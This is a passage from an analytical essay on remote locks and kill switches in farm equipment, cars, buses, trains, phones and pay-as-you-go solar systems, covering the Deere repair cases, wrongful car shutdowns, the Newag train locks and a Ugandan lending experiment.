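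Farmers often couldn't tell beforehand whether they needed a dealer. The FTC found that just 185 of the 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve came with a message to contact one. Dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour in 2024, often plus travel, but waiting could cost more than the repair because bad weather can ruin a ripe crop. A farm at harvest is in much the same position as the newspaper in Klein and colleagues' example, which can't go even a day without its press.

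### The stolen machines of Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealership. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, says they moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya but couldn't use them because somebody had locked them remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credits the dealer, Agrotek, with disabling them and says GPS last showed the equipment in the village of Zakhan Yurt. DW points out that CNN relied on an unnamed source in Melitopol, so the details are uncertain, including whether the dealer needed Deere's help.

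Many people enjoyed this story. An invading army had taken the machines from the dealer, who presumably wanted them locked, so the command served their owner, as the activation lock on a stolen phone does. CNN's source said, though, that the thieves could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

Critics of Deere saw the same event as a warning. The writer Cory Doctorow argued that Deere, a government that could give Deere orders, or a hacker who broke into its systems could disable a farmer's tractor as well as a looter's. He was right that the technology isn't safe just because it was first used against thieves. But he was arguing about what could happen. The FTC didn't accuse Deere of remotely stopping a customer's tractor, and farmers complained mostly about the price and delay of repairs.

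### Copyright law, a memorandum and Colorado

Farmers who wanted to bypass the locks themselves first had to deal with copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which include a tractor's software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in 2015 granted one for owners repairing vehicles, including tractors. Deere had opposed it, arguing that the buyer of a vehicle gets only an implied licence to use the software. In 2018 the Librarian extended the exemption to let owners get help from others, and it remains in force after renewals in 2021 and 2024. But the exemption doesn't legalize selling tools for breaking the locks, and few farmers can write their own.

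In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organisation. Deere promised to make its tools and software available on "Fair and Reasonable terms". In return, the federation gave up some of farmers' political leverage by agreeing to encourage its state branches not to support repair laws that went further. Several other manufacturers later signed similar agreements. Deere interpreted the promise itself, and according to the FTC it then maintained that the memorandum required it to provide only the weaker version of its tool. 404 Media's *FTC Sues John Deere Over Its Repair Monopoly* reports that farmers found the agreement was implemented very unevenly, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Deere of not honouring it.

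A few months later, Colorado passed the first state repair law for farm equipment, which requires manufacturers to give owners and independent repair shops the software and tools they need. The FTC alleged in 2025 that Deere had still not changed what it offered in Colorado. New York and Minnesota passed broader repair laws around the same time but left out farm equipment. More states have taken up the issue since, and *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the state landscape "accelerating".

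### The lawsuits

Farmers began suing Deere in 2022, and a federal court in Illinois combined their cases. In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million and open up its repair tools for ten years. Deere (2026) stressed that the settlement involved "no finding of wrongdoing". The plaintiffs' expert had estimated that Deere's conduct led farmers to overpay by $190 million to $387.3 million (DTN, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*, 2026), so the $99 million would cover about a quarter to a half of the loss. The judge gave preliminary approval in May. Farm Policy News reports that farmers had until 14 September to object and that the court set a hearing on the settlement's fairness for 29 October.

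The FTC sued Deere in January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, and five states joined the case. Deere said the complaint rested on "flagrant misrepresentations of the facts" and punished innovation, according to DTN's *John Deere Fires Back at FTC Lawsuit* (2025). Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, had voted against suing, but the agency continued the case after he became chairman and announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that advocates were pleased but that the deal raised questions about why the administration hadn't gone to trial. Ferguson responded that farmers would get real benefits now instead of at an unknown date after more litigation, according to Paul Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*.

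The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent shops repair tools equivalent to those its dealers have. Owners and shops will be able to pair parts, clear fault codes and get a machine out of limp mode. Deere must also share any new repair tool once more than half of its American dealer locations have it. By 31 December 2026 it must let people reprogram machines offline, which should help farmers with poor internet connections. One gap is that when a Deere machine has another manufacturer's engine, Deere needs that company's approval to open up certain functions. The order lasts ten years from the day the judge enters it, and Deere agreed to comply before then.

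The order also covers electronic locks and immobilisers, which owners must be able to disable and reset when a repair requires it. Deere can first check that the user has authority over that machine, so this shouldn't help thieves much. But the locks stay on the tractors, farmers will install files written by Deere using a tool licensed from Deere, and the order doesn't limit Deere's ability to disable a machine remotely.

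### The manufacturers' reasons

Manufacturers say that the locks prevent people from disabling pollution controls. Such tampering is a real problem with diesel engines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2020 that owners had removed the controls from more than half a million diesel pickup trucks. But giving farmers access to Service ADVISOR wouldn't let them rewrite the emissions software, because its users install the software Deere supplies and can't modify it. The EPA also told the National Farmers Union in 2023 that the Clean Air Act didn't prevent independent repair. The FTC called Deere's environmental argument a pretext and quoted a dealer who described it as "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation".

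The safety argument for software locks is that a badly repaired machine weighing many tonnes can kill somebody. That is also true of trucks, yet truck manufacturers already give the makers of independent repair tools the information they need. Farmers have also always done dangerous mechanical repairs without a dealer, and they can repair brakes badly without access to the software.

Security is a better argument, since each additional person with a powerful tool is another person a hacker could steal it from. But the locks weren't keeping skilled attackers out. At a conference in August 2022, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how to take full control of a Deere touchscreen console. He needed physical access to the hardware, so he couldn't use this method to attack every tractor at once. Someone who broke into Deere's update system might, and withholding tools from farmers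 does nothing to prevent such a break-in.

Deere's concern about trade secrets is the easiest to answer, because Service ADVISOR doesn't reveal the source code even to dealers. Deere also keeps its intellectual property under the settlement.

In 2025 Deere launched Operations Center PRO Service, which lets owners reprogram ECUs, and it has now agreed to share nearly all of its dealers' capabilities. This makes it hard to believe that sharing them was ever very dangerous. A simpler explanation for the delay is that dealers almost always fit Deere's own parts, while farmers and independent shops often buy cheaper ones. Internal documents describe a strategy of "Control the Wrench", and a consultant to the company wrote, "win the service and you win the parts."

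### What farmers did about it

Some farmers disliked the locks enough to take legal risks. In 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that American farmers were installing cracked Deere software from Ukraine and elsewhere in Eastern Europe. In *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, Tsai (2026) quotes a more recent account of farmers hacking their machines just to get them running. Nobody has a good count of how many farmers did this, since they had good reason to keep quiet.

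Others bought old tractors. In January 2020 the Minneapolis Star Tribune described strong demand for models about 40 years old, including a 1979 Deere that had run for only 826 hours and sold for $61,000. Buyers wanted them partly because they were easy to repair. But a new large tractor costs several times as much, so many of these buyers might have chosen an old one even if new ones had no locks.

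There is no sign that buyers left Deere in large numbers. *Deere Right To Repair FTC Complaint* (2023), which asked the FTC to act, put the company's share of the American market for large tractors and combines at more than 50 percent. The FTC redacted the exact figures in its own complaint but said that Deere sold more of both than its two largest competitors combined in every financial year from 2012 to 2021. The repair campaign developed during those years.

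Few farmers seem to have started using the new tool either. Deere says PRO Service has about a thousand daily users, according to a WIRED article that Tsai quotes, while Americans own some 1.8 million pieces of Deere farm equipment. The low number of users is weaker evidence than it looks, because a farmer needs a repair tool on only a few days a year, and WIRED found that many customers hadn't heard of PRO Service.

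### Why they kept buying

The locks probably cost most farmers too little to justify changing brands. The plaintiffs' expert, who had no reason to keep the number small, gave two estimates of the overcharges. Even the higher one averages less than $2,000 for each of the more than 200,000 members of the settlement class, spread over several years. A new large tractor costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a farmer who replaces only some machines has to make two manufacturers' equipment work together.

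The expert's figure leaves out lost time, which can matter more. In 2023 the consumer group US PIRG estimated that breakdowns cost American farmers $3 billion a year in lost time and that repair restrictions added another $1.2 billion to their repair bills. These numbers cover all manufacturers, but PIRG based them on a survey of just 53 farmers, so they could easily be far too high. An average also doesn't show the difference between a farmer who pays a little extra each winter and one who loses part of a crop.

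Buyers also had trouble working out what the locks would cost them. Deere said that it kept no list of which fault codes a customer could clear without a dealer, and that compiling one would take engineers 16 hours for each model. A farmer choosing a tractor would have had at least as much trouble finding this out. In June 2025 the judge in the FTC case reasoned similarly when he refused Deere's request for an early judgment. He noted that even farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a machine might not appreciate what the restrictions would cost over its life, which can be 20 years or more.

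Farmers who left Deere might still depend on a dealer, because other large manufacturers also restricted their repair software. Deere had more than 1,500 dealer locations in the United States and Canada, so its dealers were often the closest, which matters when a combine breaks down during harvest. Some farmers therefore had good reason to choose Deere for its dealers, even though they resented having to use them.

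A farmer who switched from Deere to another brand would have paid the full cost of switching and had almost no effect on Deere's policy. Joining a lawsuit or supporting a repair law cost much less and could change the policy for everyone, so it made sense for farmers to campaign against Deere while still driving its tractors. The campaign eventually worked, although it took more than a decade and Deere lost hardly any customers over the policy.

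## Cars, buses and trains that can be stopped remotely

Deere's software cuts an engine's power when a sensor reports a fault, whereas a starter interrupter keeps a working car from starting because the driver has missed a loan payment. The interrupter is a small box with a GPS receiver and a mobile connection, wired into the circuit that starts the engine. When the lender sends a command, the box breaks the circuit and the car won't start. Some older models needed a new code after each payment and disabled the car without one.

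Lenders mostly put the devices in cars bought by people with poor credit, often at "buy-here, pay-here" dealers, which sell used cars and also lend the money for them. In 2014 the New York Times reported that about two million American vehicles had one. Lenders say the device lets them accept borrowers they would otherwise refuse, which is plausible because a car that won't start is much easier to repossess. If so, a borrower's only alternative may be having no car, so we can't conclude from a signed contract that the borrower doesn't mind the device.

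### Wrongful shutdowns

The best-documented abuses are those of USASF Servicing, which managed loans for a chain of 31 dealerships in the American Southeast. Under its procedures, the device played warning tones for the first four days after a missed payment and disabled the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. Consumer Finance Monitor (2023) reports that USASF admitted disabling cars at least 5,200 times when the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. The company blamed programming, system and human errors.

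The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that polices consumer lending, sued USASF in August 2023. It said the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and, counting warning tones, had wrongly activated its devices nearly 80,000 times. USASF went bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the bureau won by default. In November 2024, the court awarded $32.6 million in relief to consumers and a $10 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Those sums also cover other misconduct, such as billing customers twice for insurance, and the bankrupt company may not be able to pay them.

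The judgment bound only USASF and rested on a general ban on unfair practices. Some states have more specific rules. A 2012 California law requires buy-here, pay-here dealers to disclose the device, warn the borrower before using it, and let the borrower start a disabled car for 24 hours in an emergency. The emergency start helps someone who has to get a sick child to hospital. The warnings would have helped USASF's customers less, because the company already had a warning procedure that its software and staff didn't follow.

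Besides a lender's mistakes, drivers face the risk of deliberate misuse. In February 2010 customers of Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, began calling to say that their cars wouldn't start or that the horns wouldn't stop. The dealership thought the cars had mechanical problems. Police then arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old former employee. The dealership had closed his account when it dismissed him, but he allegedly logged in with a colleague's password. Schneier (2010), in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, quotes a report that Ramos-Lopez first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 cars with the device and worked through it alphabetically.

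He reached more than 100 cars. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that some owners had to pay for tow trucks and lost wages because they couldn't get to work. One password was enough to stop cars all over a city, a small example of the danger Nvidia's security chief described when he argued against kill switches in chips. The dealership promised "extra measures" to prevent a repeat, but kept the devices.

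### Features that disappear after the sale

Carmakers can also use their control over software to remove a single feature. In November 2019 Tesla sold a used Model S to a dealer at auction. The car came with driver-assistance software that had originally cost $8,000, and the dealer advertised the car as having it. Tesla then checked its records remotely, decided that nobody had paid for the software, and deleted it. The man who bought the car from the dealer that December found the features missing, and Tesla offered to sell them to him.

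The website Jalopnik published his story in February 2020, other outlets picked it up, and Tesla soon restored the software, blaming a miscommunication. The publicity changed Tesla's decision about that car, but apparently not its general practice. In 2022 an independent Tesla specialist described another used Model S, in which Tesla had years earlier replaced a small battery with a bigger one. After the car had changed hands twice, Tesla noticed the mismatch and used software to cut the car's range by about 80 miles. It asked for $4,500 to restore the range, but backed down after the story spread online.

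Each owner got the feature back because a journalist or a well-known specialist took up his case, which is little help to owners whose cases get no publicity. Lost sales can't explain either reversal, since Tesla delivered about 36 percent more cars in 2020 than in 2019.

BMW did respond to weak demand. It had built heated seats into cars and used software to keep them off until the customer paid. In 2022 drivers discovered that BMW was charging about $18 a month for them in South Korea, and people around the world ridiculed the idea. In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's head of sales, told Autocar magazine that the company had stopped doing this. He said few customers had signed up and that people felt they were paying twice, which he thought was untrue.

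BMW's customers could easily show their disapproval by ordering heated seats outright when they bought the car, a choice that farmers who disliked Deere's locks did not have. BMW's retreat was also only partial, since it went on selling software features such as driver assistance by subscription. Buyers seem to have objected mainly to paying again for hardware they already owned, and much less to BMW's ability to turn features on and off.

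### The supposed American mandate for 2027

Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, says it is untrue that every new car will have a government kill switch from 2027. Many Americans have read this claim, and Hughes says it persists because of related facts.

Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, to mandate technology in new passenger cars that detects a drunk or impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The car's own system would trigger this. The section doesn't give the police or any other agency a way to send the car a command, and doesn't require a network connection.

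The date is also wrong, because NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline for issuing the standard. Manufacturers get at least two years to comply once the agency issues it, so even a standard issued today couldn't bind them before the end of 2028. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to block funding for the mandate.

Opponents reasonably worry that a system that wrongly judges a driver to be drunk would strand a sober person. With well over 200 million licensed drivers in the country, even a very low error rate would strand many people. Such a failure would be closer to Deere's limp mode than to a government-controlled kill switch, but the driver would still be stuck.

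### The Oslo bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, is one of the few buyers to have examined a vehicle's digital systems to see what its maker could do. In 2025 it put two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese company and the world's largest bus manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* reports that Ruter released the results on 28 October, after letting the newspaper Aftenposten follow the test.

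Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card, which let the manufacturer access the control system for the battery and power supply to update software and diagnose faults. "In theory", Ruter wrote, the manufacturer could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter doesn't claim that Yutong had ever done so, or that Ruter's own testers had stopped the bus that way. Ruter's fears about surveillance proved unfounded because the cameras had no internet connection. The testers also found security holes in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's operator fixed them.

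The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air. Because the two buses also differed in age, the test can't show that this is a difference between Chinese and European buses, though many people took it that way. A new European bus may well have the same kind of connection.

Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions, not driving. This contradicts Ruter on whether the connection reaches the power supply. Ruter had physical access to the bus and no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in its own fleet, so its account is more believable. Yutong may well send updates only with approval, but that practice doesn't limit what the connection allows.

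Later accounts made the finding sound worse. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, states that Ruter "concluded that Yutong's buses posed a national security risk". Ruter's own conclusion was more modest and more practical. It found that an operator can easily cut the bus off because only one channel connects its critical systems to the outside world. Ruter began installing equipment that delays incoming signals so its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It also promised stricter security requirements for future purchases and took the matter to the Ministry of Transport.

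Ruter could solve the problem this easily because a bus can drive without a connection. A 5G base station has to stay online, and an F-35 becomes steadily less capable without fresh data. Ruter expects its advantage to shrink. It compares the electronics in today's buses to those in a 2016 car, and warns that newer buses will be harder to isolate because driver-assistance systems will connect their parts.

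Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had 469 Chinese electric buses, 262 of them made by Yutong. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that the Danish civil protection agency had warned Movia that someone could exploit connected subsystems to disrupt services, though the agency said it knew of no case where this had happened. A Movia manager said the problem concerned all vehicles with Chinese electronics, not just Chinese buses. In Britain, which had about 700 Yutong buses, the Department for Transport began looking into the risk with the National Cyber Security Centre. None of the three countries ordered operators to take the buses off the road in response to the test.

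### The trains that stopped at rivals' workshops

Some trains in Poland contained code that could stop them from running. Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in the south-west, owned 11 Impuls electric trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag. In 2021 they were due for a major overhaul. An independent workshop, SPS, won the contract against Newag and one other bidder. After SPS did the work, the trains wouldn't start, and SPS couldn't find out why. It faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €500,000), according to Rollingstock, and the railway sent trains back to Newag, which got them running for an extra fee.

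SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who copied the program from the trains' onboard computers and worked out what it did. Woźniak's *Newag admits* summarises the conditions they found. Some trains locked up after standing still for a set time. Others locked up if GPS placed them inside areas that matched the sites of independent workshops. One train, 31WE-015, would not run from 21 November to 1 December and from 21 December to 1 January every year. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

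The locks were in the train's own software and needed no outside command, so keeping the train offline would not have helped. The owner didn't know about them, and nothing showed that the train had been locked on purpose, so the rival workshop looked incompetent.

The researchers unlocked most of the trains by changing only the onboard computer's settings, which are stored in a different kind of memory from its program. They left the program alone because a train with altered software would have needed new safety certification. This method didn't work on 31WE-015, because its lock depended on the date. According to *We've not been trained for this*, a talk summary by q3k, one of the researchers, operators told members of parliament that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took ten minutes.

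### Newag's denial

Newag says it never installed anything designed to cause breakdowns or to keep competitors from servicing its trains. Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) gives two main arguments. The first is that Newag had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and unreliable trains would damage the other 95 percent. The second is that SPS was bound to run into trouble, because it had neither the software nor a licence for the job it had taken on.

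The argument about motive is somewhat persuasive, but a company can care about a small line of business if it is profitable. Missing software might explain why a workshop can't finish an overhaul, but not why a train's computer would contain the workshop's coordinates.

Newag has also suggested that the researchers or other competitors tampered with the software. This fits poorly with the order of events, since SPS hired the researchers because the trains already wouldn't start. It fits even less well with Newag's own lawsuit, in which the company stated that the researchers had installed no modified software. Poland's national computer emergency team read the researchers' reports and found them credible, according to Olszewski (2025), a secretary of state at the digital ministry. Somebody other than the researchers almost certainly added the locks, but no court has found that Newag did.

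### The lawsuits and the investigations

Newag sued SPS and the researchers in a Warsaw court for copyright infringement and unfair competition, demanding almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million). The trial opened on 28 August 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private.

The copyright claim depends partly on Top System, a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that a lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it, meaning turn it back into readable code, to correct errors, including by disabling a function that interferes with the program's operation. Newag replies that the researchers changed only a stored value, so they corrected no error and didn't need to read the program. This argument is weak, because they could hardly have known which value to change without reading it. Newag argues more convincingly that the railway never bought a licence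 for the control software, in which case neither the railway nor its contractor was a lawful purchaser. A public buyer can avoid that dispute by insisting on the software rights when it orders the trains.

The authorities have moved slowly. Newag says the competition authority, UOKiK, declined to open a case in 2022. After the press revealed the findings in December 2023, UOKiK sent more than 50 requests for information, and it is considering whether anyone abused a dominant position. Prosecutors in Kraków are running a criminal investigation. Myrcha (2025), a secretary of state at the justice ministry, told parliament that one of the investigation's most important aims is to identify who introduced the locks. He added that the evidence so far didn't justify treating the case as the crime of endangering many people.

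### Who still buys from Newag

The scandal does not seem to have hurt Newag's sales. Newag (2026) reports a pre-tax profit of 431.7 million złoty for 2025, up from 150.4 million the year before. As with F-35 deliveries, though, these profits mostly reflect earlier orders. mBank's *Backlog pewny, pipeline obiecujący* (2026), an analyst's note from May, states that no customer had made a claim over the alleged locks and that Newag had lost no contracts, but mBank may be repeating what Newag's management told it.

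A new order is better evidence. In January 2026 the Lesser Poland region bought seven more trains for 382.6 million złoty, according to Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026). They are 45WE Impuls, the same type that had locked up at SPS. The region placed the order under a framework agreement which dates from September 2024, nine months after the locks became national news.

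Polish regions have few other suppliers to choose from. mBank estimates that Newag has historically won 35 to 50 percent of the volume in the regional tenders it is watching. A region that excluded Newag would have only a handful of bidders and would probably pay higher prices. A region can also protect itself in the contract by demanding the software and the right to have others service the trains. And a lock that affects independent workshops is no problem for a railway that sends its trains back to Newag, which may be the easiest choice for a manager who has to run a timetable.

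## Remote locks that buyers accept

Most phone owners know about activation locks, whereas Polish railways did not know that their trains could lock themselves. Campaigners even asked governments to make the phone locks compulsory.

Erasing a stolen iPhone doesn't remove its lock, because the record tying the phone to its owner's account is on Apple's server. During setup the phone requests an activation certificate from that server, and Apple's *Activation Lock security* explains that setup can't continue without a valid one.

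The owner can lift the lock, and so can Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021) describes an online form for owners who can't unlock their devices. Apple doesn't accept requests for devices in Lost Mode, which owners turn on after losing a device, or for devices managed by a business or school. According to Apple, those organisations can use a management service to turn the lock on and off for devices they own.

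Every iPhone needs an activation certificate, locked or not, so Apple could in principle refuse to activate any phone. Few buyers seem to worry about this. A phone that is already working doesn't need a new certificate until somebody erases it, and the only refusals most owners have heard of were aimed at thieves.

### The laws of 2014 and the fall in thefts

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Minnesota passed the first state law requiring an anti-theft switch in May 2014, and California followed in August. California's law applied to smartphones made from 1 July 2015, according to Identity Week. These phones had to offer the switch during setup, though owners could decline it. FindLaw reports that the major manufacturers decided to meet California's requirements nationwide.

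Offering the lock during setup mattered because many owners wouldn't have looked for it. In a Consumer Reports survey (2015), only 46 percent of respondents protected their screens with a PIN or something stronger. But an owner who accepts whatever the phone suggests has not thought hard about who controls the lock, so widespread use is only modest evidence that owners approve of it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed California's phone kill-switch bill partly because the police might use the switch to disable people's phones. The final law made government requests to cut off service this way subject to an existing state law that generally requires a court order.

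In the 12 months after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York, according to Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015). In London the monthly number of stolen phones halved. These falls came before California's law took effect, so if locks caused them, it was the locks that companies had already introduced.

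In New York, iPhone robberies fell by 19 percent in the first five months of 2014, but robberies overall also fell, by 10 percent. Fortune (2014) also reports that thefts of Samsung phones, which had no comparable lock until that April, rose by 40 percent. In San Francisco, iPhone robberies fell by 38 percent in the six months after Apple introduced the lock, while robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12 percent.

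The difference between the brands is good evidence that the lock affected which phones thieves took. But it also suggests that some thieves switched to Samsung phones. If so, the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting thefts to other people, and the iPhone figures overstate the benefit to the public. That is an argument for requiring locks on all phones.

Elsewhere, thefts fell in some cities after the locks arrived but not in others, according to a Wall Street Journal review described by Commsrisk. San Francisco's district attorney still credited the law in 2017, when MacSurfer pointed out that larceny in the city had fallen 8 percent in a year and property crime 9 percent.

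London's success didn't last either. Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies there in 2024, more than a decade after Apple introduced the lock. Thieves on e-bikes had learned to snatch unlocked phones from people using them. Others exported the phones or broke them up for parts, just as the looters of Melitopol could still sell parts of the harvesters they stole.

In 2026 Apple turned on a further protection by default, and IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) reports that reactivations of stolen iPhones fell by 60 percent. The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) adds that iPhone thefts in London fell by 18 percent in a year, which the police attribute partly to sharing data with Apple. The fall in reactivations is better evidence of the lock's effect than the fall in thefts. *Apple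 working with British police to tackle iPhone theft* (Lovejoy, 2026) notes that London's police were also carrying out a major crackdown, and chasing thieves on e-bikes reduces thefts regardless of the phone's software.

Phone thefts and robberies in London fell from 49,136 in the first eight months of 2025 to 39,793 in the same months of 2026. The Metropolitan Police want a law requiring the industry to keep up its protections. They also report, in *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), that criminals have started posing as trusted organisations to get victims' passwords, and sometimes threatening them. A better lock makes the owner's password more valuable to criminals, so some of the danger shifts from the phone to its owner.

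### Locked devices in honest hands

Refurbishers object that the lock blocks reuse of a phone whether it was stolen or its owner gave it away and forgot to sign out. In 2019 Peter Schindler, who owned a Colorado recycling company called the Wireless Alliance, told the repair company iFixit that it was receiving 4,000 to 6,000 locked iPhones a month. Many could have gone to new users, but the company had to scrap them or take them apart. In 2024 Apple announced that it would extend the lock to parts. Repairers can't calibrate a part if the phone detects that it came from a locked iPhone, which makes locked phones less valuable to both thieves and honest recyclers.

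Apple's *Find My iPhone Activation Lock* told second-hand buyers that they were responsible for checking for the lock, and that a buyer with a locked device should contact the previous owner. A recycler emptying a donation box usually doesn't know who that is. In January 2017 Apple made the lock more secure by withdrawing a web page where anybody could check a phone's status, but the page had also protected honest buyers. iGeeksBlog's *How to check iPhone Activation Lock status online* says that hackers were thought to be using the page to find valid serial numbers, which they then wrote onto locked phones to get round the lock.

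Refurbishers want a way to release locked phones that nobody has reported stolen. But many owners never report a theft, and a thief could wait or pose as a recycler, so any release procedure will release some stolen phones. Apple has little reason to accept that, since it also sells new phones.

The same thing can happen with a computer. In 2026 somebody paid $650 for a used gaming PC through OfferUp, an online marketplace, and a few months later it stopped working after a Windows update. The PC belonged to a rental programme run by Fragile for the manufacturer NZXT, and the seller had no right to sell it. Tom's Hardware's *Redditor unknowingly buys stolen rental PC, and it gets remotely blocked* reports that Fragile sent the buyer a new computer for free, on condition that the stolen one went to the police.

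Fragile was entitled to its computer and treated the buyer generously. But the buyer had posted about the problem on Reddit, where the company replied, and someone who complained less publicly might not have got a replacement. A later buyer who had never heard of the rental programme couldn't have agreed to its lock, and people who say that buyers accept remote locks usually mean the first buyer.

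### Ford's subscription

Ford sells some drivers a feature that lets them disable their own cars remotely. If the FordPass phone app alerts the owner that somebody has opened, started or moved the car, the owner can turn on Start Inhibit, which prevents the car from starting until the driver enters a code from the owner's app. Start Inhibit never cuts power to a moving car. Once the owner has filed a police report, Ford's call centre can also work with officers to turn the feature on and locate the car.

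Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall* reports that the service is free for a year and then costs $7.99 a month in the United States. Paying for it would be much clearer evidence that buyers accept a remote lock than keeping a phone's default settings. But Ford sells the lock as part of a larger security package, and the article doesn't give the number of owners who renew.

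For a driver stuck in a car park, Start Inhibit works much like a lender's starter interrupter, but someone other than the lender decides whether to use it. Ford has also considered lender control, since it applied for a patent on remotely disabling features such as air conditioning and cruise control when a borrower falls behind on a car loan.

### How pay-as-you-go solar works

Millions of people in Africa without mains electricity have bought small solar systems that lock if they miss a payment. Fenix International, once the largest supplier in Uganda, mostly sold a 10-watt system that could run LED lamps and a radio and charge phones. Customers took the system home after paying a deposit of $5 to $10, then bought days of electricity with small payments by mobile phone. When the credit ran out, the battery stopped supplying power until they paid again. Customers who finished paying owned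 the system.

Keeping such a system offline doesn't defeat the lock, because in many designs the customer receives a code after each payment and types it into the unit.

Suppliers use locks because repossessing the equipment is rarely worth the trouble. Sending somebody to a remote village to take back a cheap solar panel may cost a lender more than the panel is worth. Borrowers know this, so without a lock they can stop paying and keep the panel. The lock prevents the borrower from holding up the lender, in the sense used in section 1.

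### The Uganda experiment

In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested how much difference the lock makes. They worked with Fenix, which also lent money for school fees to customers who had finished paying for their solar systems. Borrowers agreed to let Fenix lock the system again if they stopped paying.

In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan. They randomly assigned customers to one of three groups that were offered a loan or to a control group that was not. The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), about 6 percent of an average household's annual income. The borrower paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings, had a week free, and then owed 3,000 shillings a day for 100 days. A borrower who paid every day paid interest at an annual rate of 119 percent.

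The loans were otherwise identical, but what customers heard about the lock, and whether Fenix used it, varied:

| Group | What customers heard before accepting | After a missed payment | Loans taken | Fully repaid after 200 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secured | The system would lock | It locked | 217 | 66% |
| Surprise unsecured | The system would lock | It kept working | 376 | 52–53% |
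| Unsecured | The system would not lock | It kept working | 438 | 47% |

The lock therefore raised the share of loans that borrowers repaid in full by 19 percentage points. The surprise group shows why. Its members agreed to a lock and then learned that they wouldn't have one, so they were willing to accept a locked loan but had no lock to fear. They repaid about 5 points more often than the unsecured group. That difference measures selection, because people who expect to miss payments are less willing to accept a lock. The secured group repaid about 13 points more often than the surprise group, which measures the extra effort people make to pay when they could lose their lights.

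So about two-thirds of the improvement came from effort and one-third from selection. This split is less certain than the total, because the selection effect wasn't statistically significant and the researchers couldn't rule out that the effort and selection effects were equal. Some households in the surprise group learned about the surprise before they paid the deposit. Leaving them out raised the estimate of the lock's total effect, but effort still explained most of it.

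Gertler and colleagues give a simple model of the effort. Let v be what the electricity is worth to a household, λ the fraction of that value it loses when the system locks, w the value of staying in the lender's good books, and p the payment. A household that has the money will pay if

λv + w ≥ p.

Without a lock, λ is zero and the household pays only if it cares enough about future loans. With a complete lock, λ is 1 and keeping the lights on becomes another reason to pay. A household with no money can't pay at any value of λ, so the lock cuts off its electricity and the lender still gets nothing.

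Fenix still lost money on the loans in the experiment, with returns of −3.7 percent a month on the secured loans and −6.9 percent on the unsecured ones. The gap comes to 38 percentage points a year, though Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) put the improvement at 49 points in the published version. The losses were partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers had relaxed Fenix's usual requirements and offered larger loans. Fenix's earlier school loans, which had the lock and stricter requirements, returned 5.1 percent a month, so a lock evidently doesn't replace careful lending. Gertler, Green and Wolfram later found, in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, that requiring a refundable deposit also screens out risky borrowers, so a lender can get some of the selection effect without a lock.

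### What the borrowers gained and lost

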